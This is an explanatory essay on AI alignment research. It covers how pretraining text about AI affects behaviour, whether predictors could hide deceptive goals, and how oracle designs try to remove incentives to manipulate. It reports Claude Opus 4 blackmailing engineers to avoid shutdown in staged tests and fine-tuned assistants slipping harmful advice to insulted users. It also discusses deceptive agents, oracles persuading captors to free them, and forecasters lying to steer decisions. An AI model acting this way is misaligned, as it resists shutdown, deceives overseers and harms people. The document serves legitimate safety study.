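The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones hurt. Adding stories of misaligned AI, with thousands of documents per question, raised the rate by six points on the questions they were written for and had no effect on the others. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate on both sets, but the filter removed neutral and positive discussion as well as negative, so the drop can't be attributed to the negative discussion alone.

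All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned option on 9% of the covered questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had read extra stories of misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct a behaviour the model has seen often. According to a LessWrong summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards their rates before post-training.

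Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained each version only once, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting as an agent over many steps.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication with a larger and more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers continued training a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, either the aligned or the misaligned ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, but left out safety training, which might have masked the effect.

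On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps between them. In chat tests that resembled the documents less, the model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI did not differ consistently. Both often behaved better than a model trained on neither, and on one test of concern for human well-being, the documents about bad AI gave the better result. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either set of documents may have made alignment more salient to the models.

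This result weakens the case that stories about AI determine how advanced assistants behave, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI used far fewer synthetic tokens than Tice and colleagues did and added them only after pretraining. The timing alone probably doesn't explain the weak result, since Tice and colleagues found that late additions changed their base models more than the same kind of documents spread throughout training.

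In staged tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes this mostly to the pretrained model rather than to faulty rewards in post-training, partly because a scaled-down version of the company's post-training only slightly reduced such behaviour in a smaller model. On social media, Anthropic said the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Euronews, 2026).

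The published experiments support the weaker claim better. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with fiction about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents had nothing to do with the blackmail scenario. In smaller models, the advantage of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. This shows that text can change the behaviour, but not that frightening stories caused it. The behaviour could also have come from ordinary fiction, where human characters resort to blackmail when they are cornered.

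Training on stories about humans can be enough to change an assistant's behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character was insulted and began to slip harmful suggestions into the advice. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone, and never did so when the user stayed polite. In further experiments, the assistant took on more traits from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones. These models had already been through post-training, and the only new data was the stories, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a few stories would do in a pretraining collection.

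Other evidence suggests that later training can easily override what a model has read about how AIs behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

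The charter documents described good behaviour in a fictional trade, so this result does not directly measure the effect of stories about dangerous AI. But the effect was also fragile when the documents instead described dispatchers who maximize profit. With 2% contrary examples, the rate of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%. If pessimistic text about AI works in the same way, it may strongly influence an assistant when post-training leaves the behaviour open, but have little influence when post-training gives even a few clear examples.

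Where the effect does occur, it is a self-fulfilling forecast that no forecaster aims to fulfil. A researcher who warns that AI systems will resist shutdown hopes to be wrong, and the developers want an assistant that accepts being switched off. The pretraining loss rewards the model for predicting the warning accurately, and it would be no lower if a later assistant did resist. The forecast comes true because, when someone runs the model as the AI described, the description serves as an instruction for how to behave.

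The process can also continue from one model to the next. When an assistant misbehaves in a test, journalists and researchers write about it, and their reports become training text for later models. Each round of pretraining takes that text as given, just as the newspaper in the bank-run example took failure rates as given, so a pattern of misbehaviour could sustain itself without any model gaining from it. The small effects measured so far suggest that this loop is weak, and developers can interfere with it in every round by changing the text or the post-training.

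## What the trained network may pursue

The loss and the training procedure determine which networks score well on the developers' data, but not what those networks do with other inputs. Whether a next-token predictor has a learned goal depends on how it computes its predictions, which the loss alone does not reveal.

### Rival accounts of one predictor

Hubinger and colleagues compare the possibilities by what a network tracks and how it turns that into an output. They call what it tracks its "camera". For a language model, the natural camera is the process that turns events into training text, in which people write, websites publish, and developers collect and filter the results. An agent that secretly wanted paperclips would instead have a camera that counted paperclips.

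These are the main candidates, with what each would imply if its predictions could affect what happens next:

| What the network might be | How it chooses its output | If its output can change events |
|---|---|---|
| A loose collection of heuristics | Applies many learned shortcuts | No consistent direction |
| A myopic model of the world | Works out what its data source would most likely show next | Does not give up accuracy now to make later predictions easier |
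| A simulator of characters | Continues the text as the people in it would | Depends on the character |
| An agent minimizing its loss | Picks the output with the lowest loss, assuming that it is in training | Acts as if the text were training data |
| An agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Picks the outputs that make its predictions most accurate over time | Has reason to make the world more predictable |
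| A deceptive agent | Predicts well while that helps it survive training | Serves some other goal when it can |

Suppose a chess website has a base model write live commentary that the players can read. In pretraining, putting extra probability on "resigns" only raised the loss. On the website, calling a position hopeless might persuade a player to resign, leaving the model with twenty fewer difficult moves to predict. A myopic model of the world would write what commentators usually write about such positions. An agent maximizing long-run accuracy would have a reason to exaggerate, and a deceptive agent would exaggerate only if that helped with its own goal. All three could have given identical probabilities on every commentary in the training data.

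Hubinger and colleagues narrow the list by considering only models good enough at prediction to handle other intellectual tasks at a human level or above. They doubt that loose heuristics could reach that level, because predicting people, who pursue goals, should require some optimization. They also reject the idea that such a model would simulate only the author of a text. They expect it to represent the author's surroundings too, because those affect what the author writes, with more detail for things closer to the author.

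They argue that among the capable candidates, only a deceptive agent would have a goal unrelated to prediction. If a network pursued some other goal openly, its predictions would suffer and training would correct it. It could avoid correction only by predicting well as a means to its own goal. This argument depends on training being thorough enough to find and remove every goal that reduces accuracy. We can conclude little from it about today's models, which may still contain many heuristics.

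### Goals that belong to the characters

In janus's simulator view, a trained predictor is like a law of physics. The same law governs a rock and a person, and we don't attribute the person's ambitions to the law. Similarly, a base model can write a villain's threats and the hero's answer in one scene, then end the scene and stop simulating both. The characters have goals, but the network would continue a story in which they fail as readily as one in which they succeed.

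janus also asks what a network that really valued accurate prediction would do. It should try to make its text easier to predict, improve its own abilities and avoid being switched off. Pretraining gives it no practice at any of these, because it never scores the network on the consequences of its outputs. janus sees no evidence of an extra agent behind the characters and therefore no need to assume one.

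The pseudonymous writer porby develops a related view in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*. A system is goal agnostic if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and if a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to contain a dangerous optimizer. Such a system can still play chess to win when its prompt calls for a strong player, but its preference for winning lasts only as long as that prompt.

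porby's best argument concerns what happens to a goal that appears where it does not belong. Imagine a network trained on ordinary chess and on antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the antichess player's preferences leak into ordinary games, the network gives too much probability to moves that throw pieces away. Suppose such moves really occur 1% of the time in some position and the network gives them 10%. Its expected loss there is about 0.07 nats higher than it needs to be. Gradient descent will reduce the leak in chess while preserving the same preferences in antichess, where they help.

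As the training text becomes more varied, fewer goals could fit all of it. A network that predicts only one chess player could share that player's goal of winning without predicting any worse, but one that also predicts recipes, weather logs, computer programs and the player's opponents would make errors if it kept that goal active everywhere. The same argument applies to the goal of predicting well, since pretraining penalizes a network for distorting one prediction to help later ones. Porby contrasts this with a reinforcement learner that receives points for its total correct predictions over an episode, which could learn that goal.

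This is a good argument about goals that affect predictions on the training text. It is weaker for goals that become active only on inputs unlike that text, because they add nothing to the loss. porby replies that training does not encourage consistent behaviour far from the data either. The network may act like an agent in some regions of unusual inputs, but nothing would give it the same goal in each region unless a single hidden optimizer already controlled its behaviour in all of them.

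porby does not claim that goal-agnostic systems are safe to use. A predictor trained to imitate one particular human would have that human's preferences. A predictor conditioned to write the plans of someone who wants a catastrophe could help to bring one about. In the discussion of the *FAQ*, a reader suggests another danger: a system with no wishes of its own may be brilliant at inventing things and careless about checking their consequences. porby accepts this but classes it as accidental misuse, because people would have failed to turn the predictor into a suitably careful agent. Misuse accounts for 75–80% of porby's estimated 30% chance of an AI catastrophe. Even on this optimistic view of the network, most of the risk remains in what people do with it.

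### Predicting a writer is harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to treating language models as imitation humans, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

Suppose someone publishes a table that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A predictor is given 8633 first and must factor it to predict the rest. With larger primes, no human could do it. Similarly, a scientist who reports a measurement only has to read an instrument, but the predictor has to work out what the instrument would show.

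Training that kept lowering a network's loss could thus teach it methods that none of the writers used. Human-sounding text is poor evidence that the network thinks like a human, or that its abilities stop at a human level. But a real network may not learn to factor huge numbers. If the task is too hard for it, it will spread its probability over many numbers, and some loss will remain.

The objection is weaker against the claim that goals belong to the characters. janus already allows for a predictor that is more capable than anyone it portrays, and a network that factors a number to predict a table is still predicting. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the network may have powerful problem-solving abilities beyond those its characters display, but it doesn't settle what goals those abilities could come to serve.

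Others reject the simulator picture itself. According to a comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, Oliver Habryka called the picture's core thesis wrong, and Alexander Turner said that it isn't useful to think of language models as simulating things. Zack M. Davis defends the picture on narrower grounds. He is willing to say "prediction objective" instead of "simulation objective", but thinks people still need a word for the difference between the assistant character and the AI that produces it. That difference would remain even if the network contained nothing like a step-by-step simulation of the world.

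### How another goal could arise inside a good predictor

People plan for years ahead, so a network that predicts them well needs some ability to work out long-term plans. Hubinger and colleagues worry that gradient descent could repurpose this ability, so that a network that starts by predicting what a planner would write next ends up making plans of its own.

Another possible route requires no change in training. To predict the solution to a hard problem, a capable network might search internally through possible algorithms and run the one that works best. The network could then be running an algorithm that pursues a goal of its own. An agent that cared about people would try to avoid this, but a pure predictor would have no reason to avoid it if the prediction were still correct.

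A network that manages its own limited computation might also fail to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Rearranging its internal work to predict better is harmless. But if it treated outside computers or people as more resources for prediction, it would have become an agent that changes the world to predict more accurately. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a network makes this distinction correctly, unless researchers can deceive it about its situation.

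porby has tried to construct the most plausible route to a hidden goal. Gradient descent might find a general-purpose optimizer that is useful for nearly every prediction and easy to point at a new target. As it improves, it comes to understand that it is in training. Then its target changes from "predict this text" to "do something else, and predict the text for now". porby doubts each part of the story: that training would favour an optimizer so easy to redirect, that the change could happen too fast for gradient descent to push back, and that the optimizer would predict as well as before with an extra task to carry out.

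### Why a prediction goal may be easy to learn

Hubinger and colleagues' main reason for optimism is that prediction is a simple goal. Their argument builds on two accounts of how training can lead to deception.

Two accounts describe how training could produce a network that behaves well only as a strategy. In the first, the network starts by learning rough substitutes for what the developers want. Its understanding of the world then improves faster than its goals do, until it understands the training objective without sharing it, and pretending to share it becomes the best strategy. In the second, the path of training matters little, and gradient descent tends to find networks that take less information to specify. A network with a short, simple goal can work out that it should behave well during training, so training may favour it over one that has to store a long, complicated goal.

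Both stories depend on the intended goal being complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a network that already understands the world, because people's preferences take many details to specify. Predicting text also requires enormous knowledge, but nearly all of it is knowledge of the world, which a deceptive network would need too. Beyond that knowledge, a text predictor needs only an instruction to output whatever is likely to come next. That instruction may be as short as any rival goal, in which case a deceptive network would be no simpler.

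The network also has to represent where its data come from, in a way that extends to cases training never covered. It could predict what certain websites would have published, or whatever would reach its input by any route. Specifying the source precisely could take a lot of information, and a deceptive agent could avoid this by choosing whichever interpretation served its goal. But that agent would have to specify its goal in the world, which also takes information. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend on which description is longer, and suggest that developers collect their data as straightforwardly as possible.

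They add that a network must understand that it is in training and care about the future to be deceptive, and that pretraining rewards this understanding only slightly and does not directly reward caring about the future. Jacob Pfau replied that a network should benefit more from understanding its situation as developers clean their data more strictly. Hubinger agreed that this understanding helps in pretraining, but said it helps less there than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world.

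Nobody can yet measure how much information a goal takes up inside a network. The simplicity argument implies that a deceptive predictor is less likely than a deceptive agent trained to satisfy human preferences, but it gives no estimate of how likely either is.

This argument also covers only pretraining. After RLHF, the model may still be a predictor, but one that predicts only a particular kind of text, such as the replies of a helpful assistant. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. Training might instead keep the part of the predicted assistant that optimizes and discard the part that models a person. The right sort of assistant could also take longer to describe than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward, in which case the argument for expecting deception would apply again. Mixing ordinary pretraining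 into RLHF, or penalizing the model for moving far from its original probabilities, might help keep it a predictor.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company building a machine to predict anything from data. Someone at the company worries that the machine will favour self-fulfilling prophecies, since those come true. The reassuring reply is that it only looks for patterns and does not choose predictions for their effects. The story then undermines this reply, partly by comparing the machine to a prediction market. A trader who can influence an event can bet on it, make it happen and profit. If parts of a predictor gain weight whenever they are right, a part that could influence events could gain weight in the same way.

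The comparison fits a system that keeps learning from the results of its own published forecasts, but not a network in pretraining. The story also raises the question of what a network that has finished training on old text will do when someone first asks it for a forecast that matters.

Take the theatre appeal again. A published forecast of p gives it a chance of 0.3 + 0.5p, and suppose that with no forecast at all its chance would be 45%. A predictor could follow any of these rules:

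| Rule | Forecast | Chance of success after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what would happen without a forecast | 45% | 52.5% |
| Find the forecast that will be accurate once published | 60% | 60% |
| Find the forecast with the lowest expected log loss | 82% | 71% |

The model's forecast has no effect on an appeal that ended years before the model existed. If 45% of such appeals succeeded, all three rules give a forecast of 45%. They also give the same predictions for every other old document, so training on more old text would not favor one rule over the others.

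Old text can teach a model how people respond to forecasts, because it contains reports of bank runs, analyses of opinion polls and, increasingly, accounts of what happened after an AI system made a prediction. A model could learn the formula for the appeal quite precisely from these sources, but it would not learn whether to apply the formula to the forecast it is about to make.

A predictor that did apply it might reason step by step that a forecast of 45% would lead to 52.5%, a forecast of 52.5% to about 56%, and so on towards 60%. It could also solve the equation directly. A base model might do this without any goal, because the text calls for a careful forecaster and careful forecasters reason this way. The same reasoning gives no single answer for the bank run, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent.

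porby agrees that training leaves such predictions open in principle, but thinks the prompt will usually settle them. A document by a cautious central banker and one by a doom-laden columnist would lead a predictor to different fixed points. To choose harmful ones across many different prompts, the network would already need a consistent bias in that direction. This is a good reason not to expect a hidden strategy. It offers less comfort about any single forecast, since the columnist's 90% would still empty the bank.

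### What it would mean to ignore one's own influence

A consequence-blind predictor chooses its prediction without considering how that prediction will affect the outcome. This definition leaves open what the predictor should assume in place of that effect.

The table's 45% for the theatre appeal is the chance if no forecast appears. If villagers expect a forecast every year, its absence might alarm them and make the chance much lower. The predictor could instead assume that the paper reprints last year's forecast, or that it prints a random number, in which case the average chance would be 55%. All three assumptions remove the influence of the actual prediction, but they give different answers.

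It is also unclear which predictions count as the predictor's own. Suppose two newspapers run copies of the same model, and each copy is given the information that the other has published a forecast. The other paper's forecast is an ordinary fact about the world, and ignoring it would be a mistake. But the copies will probably produce the same forecast, so each could infer its own from the other's.

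The problem arises even within a single answer. A language model writes a forecast one token at a time, and each token then becomes part of its input. After writing "The appeal will almost certainly", it should continue consistently. So it must take its earlier words into account but ignore the influence of the word it is choosing, even though readers respond only to the whole sentence.

A single forecast also cannot show whether a model is consequence-blind. A forecast of 60% might come from solving for the fixed point, or from remembering that 60% of similar appeals succeeded after similar publicity. Looking inside the network would help only if researchers could show that it used information about its own influence to choose the forecast. The work on planned rhymes found that a network can hold information that does not affect its output.

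### Tests of goal-directedness in assistants

Most experiments on the goals of language models use post-trained models, and give them a goal to pursue. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities towards a goal in the prompt. They defined goal-directedness as

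GD = (actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − result of random actions)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. A score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involved toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%, so careful work meant measuring many times and averaging the results. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well during the full task.

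For example, towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17.2 centimetres but its towers average 16.1, it scores 0.5.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not make it fully goal-directed.

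The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. But the score does not measure what other goals the models may have been pursuing. Everitt and colleagues point out that post-training may have taught them to keep answers short or finish quickly, and either goal would look like a lack of effort on the blocks. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

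Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open post-trained model from OpenAI, navigate text mazes to reach a goal square. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

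When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But in mazes with no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, it had learned a very modest tendency that nobody specified and that competed with the goal in the prompt.

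The team then trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a map of the maze with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A probe could also predict the model's next move from the activity just before the model answered, with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

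Arghal and colleagues found that altering the activity in a single layer at the positions they had probed did not change the model's choices. Changes had an effect only when made across all layers at once, at certain other positions. They therefore leave open whether the maps and plans they decoded cause the model's behaviour. They had also put the goal in the prompt, so their findings are as consistent with a character wanting to reach the square as with the network itself wanting to.

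### What is known about base models

There is much less evidence about models that have only been through pretraining. The nearest thing to a test of their preferences comes from Tice and colleagues, who had base models choose between aligned and misaligned actions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training text greatly reduced the misaligned choices. Because the choices changed so much with the training text, they look more like predictions about the AI in the scenario than a fixed preference of the network. The test can't rule out a fixed preference, because a base model picking an option is always also predicting what someone in that document would pick.

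It is generally difficult to learn what models want by asking them. A base model that continues an interview with "I want to stay switched on" may just be predicting what a robot in a story would say. There would be evidence that the model had a goal of its own if its outputs consistently departed from good prediction in ways that favoured the same result, across different characters and kinds of text.

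Anthropic's persona selection account, published in 2026, applies the simulator view to assistants. In this account, pretraining teaches a network to produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain why training on a few stories about insulted advisers changed how GPT-4.1 treated rude users. The account is about where an assistant's traits come from, and the evidence for it does not establish that the assistant character is the only thing in the network with goals.

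The hypothesis that matters most for the worry about accuracy is that the trained network is an agent that makes the world easier to predict. No published experiment appears to test directly whether a pretrained language model steers its text, or its readers, towards predictability. Hubinger and colleagues propose a simple test in their appendix on signs of agency. Researchers would tell a model that people will try to carry out whatever it predicts, ask it what experiment those people will run and how it will turn out, and check whether it favours simple experiments. They would then repeat the questions after telling the model that people will ignore its answer.

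For forecasts, a better test would measure how readers respond to different published numbers, as in the theatre example. The researchers could then tell the model that its answer will be public and see whether its forecast moves to the fixed point or goes past it, to a number that is less accurate but makes the outcome more certain. Only the second result would suggest that the model was giving up honesty to make the outcome more predictable.

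For text, researchers could compare a model's continuations with human ones from the same openings and check whether the model's become easier to predict. That alone would prove little, because a model that repeats itself produces very predictable text even if it isn't pursuing predictability. Everitt and colleagues saw weaker models get stuck repeating the same action. A convincing test would have to show that the model finds other ways to reach predictable text when researchers block the easy one.

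## Oracle designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate

Nobody has yet shown whether a trained language model would steer people towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Some researchers have looked for ways to use a forecaster safely even if it tried to do this. Most of this work builds on the idea of an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions.

### Why answers are still actions

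LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They took up the idea because controlling a superintelligent system in general had proved harder than expected. An oracle has fewer ways to do harm because it cannot move money or run machinery, and people can think about its answer before acting.

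*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains that the main difficulty with oracles is that even one in a perfectly sealed box affects the world through what people read. A capable oracle might feign benevolence, offer bribes or give answers whose later effects lead to its release. The paper mentions informal role-playing games in which one person, playing the oracle, tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that a text channel leaves plenty of room for persuasion.

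Since nobody knows how capable such systems will become, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that always picks the answer with the highest expected reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would let it escape, and that escaping would bring it the highest reward. If it is rewarded in the ordinary way, this oracle will give that answer. A base model may be nothing like this, but a design that works for such an oracle should also work for a less dangerous one.

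### The counterfactual oracle

The operators could shut the oracle down after each answer, before anyone reads the answer. If the oracle seeks only the reward it receives before the shutdown, it has no incentive to manipulate readers. But that reward can't depend on whether the answer is useful, because nobody has had time to check it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets round this by sometimes checking an answer that nobody ever reads. One round goes as follows:

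1. The operators ask about a measurable quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random event E, called an erasure, happens with some small probability.
3. If E does not happen, the oracle gets zero reward and the operators shut it down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, looks it up in a source that the operators chose in advance, and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o).

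The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. The expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by the expected score in rounds where E happens. The oracle cannot change the probability of E, so it can only raise the expected score in those rounds. Nobody reads its answer in them, so the answer cannot affect F. This restores the assumption that makes proper scoring rules reward honesty, and the best report is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the report.

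In the theatre example, the counterfactual oracle does best by answering 45%, the appeal's chance of success without a forecast, whereas ordinary scoring rules reward answering 82% or 100%.

Training on erased rounds can also teach the oracle to ignore its own influence, which training on old text cannot do. The oracle answers live questions without knowing whether E will happen. If it reported the self-fulfilling 60%, its expected squared error in the erased rounds would be 0.0225 higher than if it reported 45%, so training on those rounds would push its answer back toward 45%.

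### How much feedback a 1% chance gives

The probability of E makes no difference to an ideal maximizer, since it multiplies every expected reward by the same number. It does matter for a system that has to learn, because that system gets feedback only when an erasure happens.

Suppose E has a 1% chance and a newspaper asks about 1,000 appeals. On average, the oracle gets feedback in 10 rounds and readers get the other 990 forecasts. The first erasure takes 100 rounds on average, and there is a 37% chance of none in the first 100. If the oracle had to estimate the 45% success rate from 10 erased appeals alone, its standard error would be about 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 100 erasures, or 10,000 appeals. Raising the chance of E to 10% would provide feedback ten times as fast, but readers would lose a tenth of the forecasts.

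A system already trained on old appeals would need fewer erasures. Operators can also ask many questions in one round and add up the scores, because the design doesn't limit how much the oracle writes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned baseline profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, each company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of its forecast, so a company with a baseline of 6 and a forecast of 6 would earn 7.8.

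The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. Under the profit formula, a perfect counterfactual forecast equals the baseline, but publishing it raises the profit to 1.3 times the baseline, which gives an average squared error of about 19. The self-consistent forecast would have been 1.75 times the baseline, or 10.5 for the company in the example. The experiment shows that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its forecast were erased. It does not test whether the design restrains a manipulative system, because this network learned only from rounds it could not influence.

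### Where the counterfactual design fails

Readers often want to know what will happen after they have read the answer. If the newspaper prints the oracle's forecast of 45%, the appeal's chance of success rises to 52.5%, so the forecast is too low by the time readers can use it.

Other questions get no useful answer because no one runs the relevant test when the forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer this only if doctors try the treatment when E happens, without having seen the forecast.

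The automated checker must also be impossible to manipulate. It receives the oracle's answer as input, so a flaw in its software could let a carefully written answer change the recorded score. E needs similar protection. If the score is negative squared error, the oracle gets a negative score after an erasure and zero after an ordinary round, so an oracle with any influence over E would gain by preventing erasures. Adding a constant to make every score positive would instead give it an incentive to cause them.

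People can also spoil the design by asking again after an erasure. Suppose the newspaper puts the question to a second oracle and prints its answer. The first oracle's score now depends on what happens after readers see the second forecast. If the second oracle forecasts 45%, the appeal has a 52.5% chance, so that is the first oracle's best answer. If every erased oracle has a replacement and they all reason alike, the only consistent answer is 60%, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to exclude. In the bank-run example, all three self-consistent forecasts would be possible again.

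The designers therefore have to choose the question, the source of the recorded outcome, the scoring rule and the chance of E. They also have to decide what everyone will do when an answer is missing, and follow that plan even if the question is urgent.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can write. The designers list the permitted answers, in the extreme case only "yes" and "no", and leave out any that might lead to escape. To allow more general answers, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

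For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, with the question being which share will do best over the next week. If there are m companies and the one the oracle names comes r-th, its reward could be

R = (m − r) / (m − 1)

With five companies, naming the best earns 1, naming the second best earns 0.75 and naming the worst earns 0.

The reward has to be episodic, meaning the oracle seeks only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

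Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. But if they can judge the halves only together, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message and both can gain from it. The design is best suited to questions that break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

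A short list of possible answers also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If the oracle can answer only with a whole percentage from 0 to 100, it has 101 options, which is less than 7 bits, and none of them could persuade anyone to open the box. But in the bank run example, an oracle that maximized its log score would still announce the panic by choosing 97%. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that questions like this are the worst to ask, because the oracle's answer determines the outcome instead of describing it.

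One recommendation is to ask the oracle only questions whose answers stay the same whether or not people hear them, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving", where the best answer if the oracle stayed silent is still the best after it speaks. Suppose a newspaper asks which of two villages' appeals will raise more money, and without a prediction one would raise £5,000 and the other £4,000. If being named brings in an extra £500, only the first village is a correct answer. If it brings in £3,000, whichever village the oracle names will raise more. The designers therefore need to know roughly how people will respond before they can tell whether a question is safe.

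The design allows questions that have no clear right answer. For example, to find a promising research project, the designers could fund the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out, by whatever standard they like. This makes the oracle more useful, but its reward then depends on people's judgement as well as recorded facts. An oracle that could predict the judges would do best by choosing the project that will impress them most, which may not be the one that helps people most.

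### Scoring two forecasters against each other

The counterfactual oracle design hides some of the oracle's answers, and the low-bandwidth design limits the answers an oracle can give. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) changes the score so that a forecaster gains nothing from a more predictable outcome.

The design is for decisions in which someone has several options and asks each forecaster what would happen under each one. As the example of the two treatments showed, a single forecaster can gain by lying about one option so that people choose another. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when people always take the option that looks best.

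Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit where a certain kind of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecaster would lead the hospital to provide the care, and its expected squared error would be 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claimed that 95% of patients die even with the care, the hospital would withhold it, and on average 70 more of every 100 patients would die. The forecaster's honest prediction of 90% without care would then have an expected squared error of only 0.09.

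Now suppose the hospital asks two forecasters and pays each the difference between its own score and the other's. In general, with n forecasters, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [sum of s(pⱼ, q) over the other forecasters j] / (n − 1)

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score, and p and q are the forecast and true probabilities for the option that the hospital takes. Since both forecasters face the same outcome, a more predictable one raises both ordinary scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Making the outcome less predictable gains nothing either, for the same reason.

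The decision rule matters too. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker judges each option only by the most favourable forecast for it, which here means the lowest predicted death rate. This is how several pairs of reports would work out:

| Reports | Hospital's choice | A's expected squared error | B's expected squared error | A's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
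| Both claim 95% die with care | No care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| A claims 95% die with care, B is honest | Care | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| Both claim 10% die without care | No care | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| A claims 10% die without care, B is honest | No care | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.64 |

If both forecasters exaggerate the danger of care, each earns zero. Either could earn 0.56 by telling the truth, because the hospital would act on its more favourable forecast. If both understate the danger of withholding care, either could tell the truth without changing the hospital's decision and earn 0.64 from the other's error. Neither shared lie is therefore an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

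Hudson proves this in general for two or more forecasters. It is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that option are honest.

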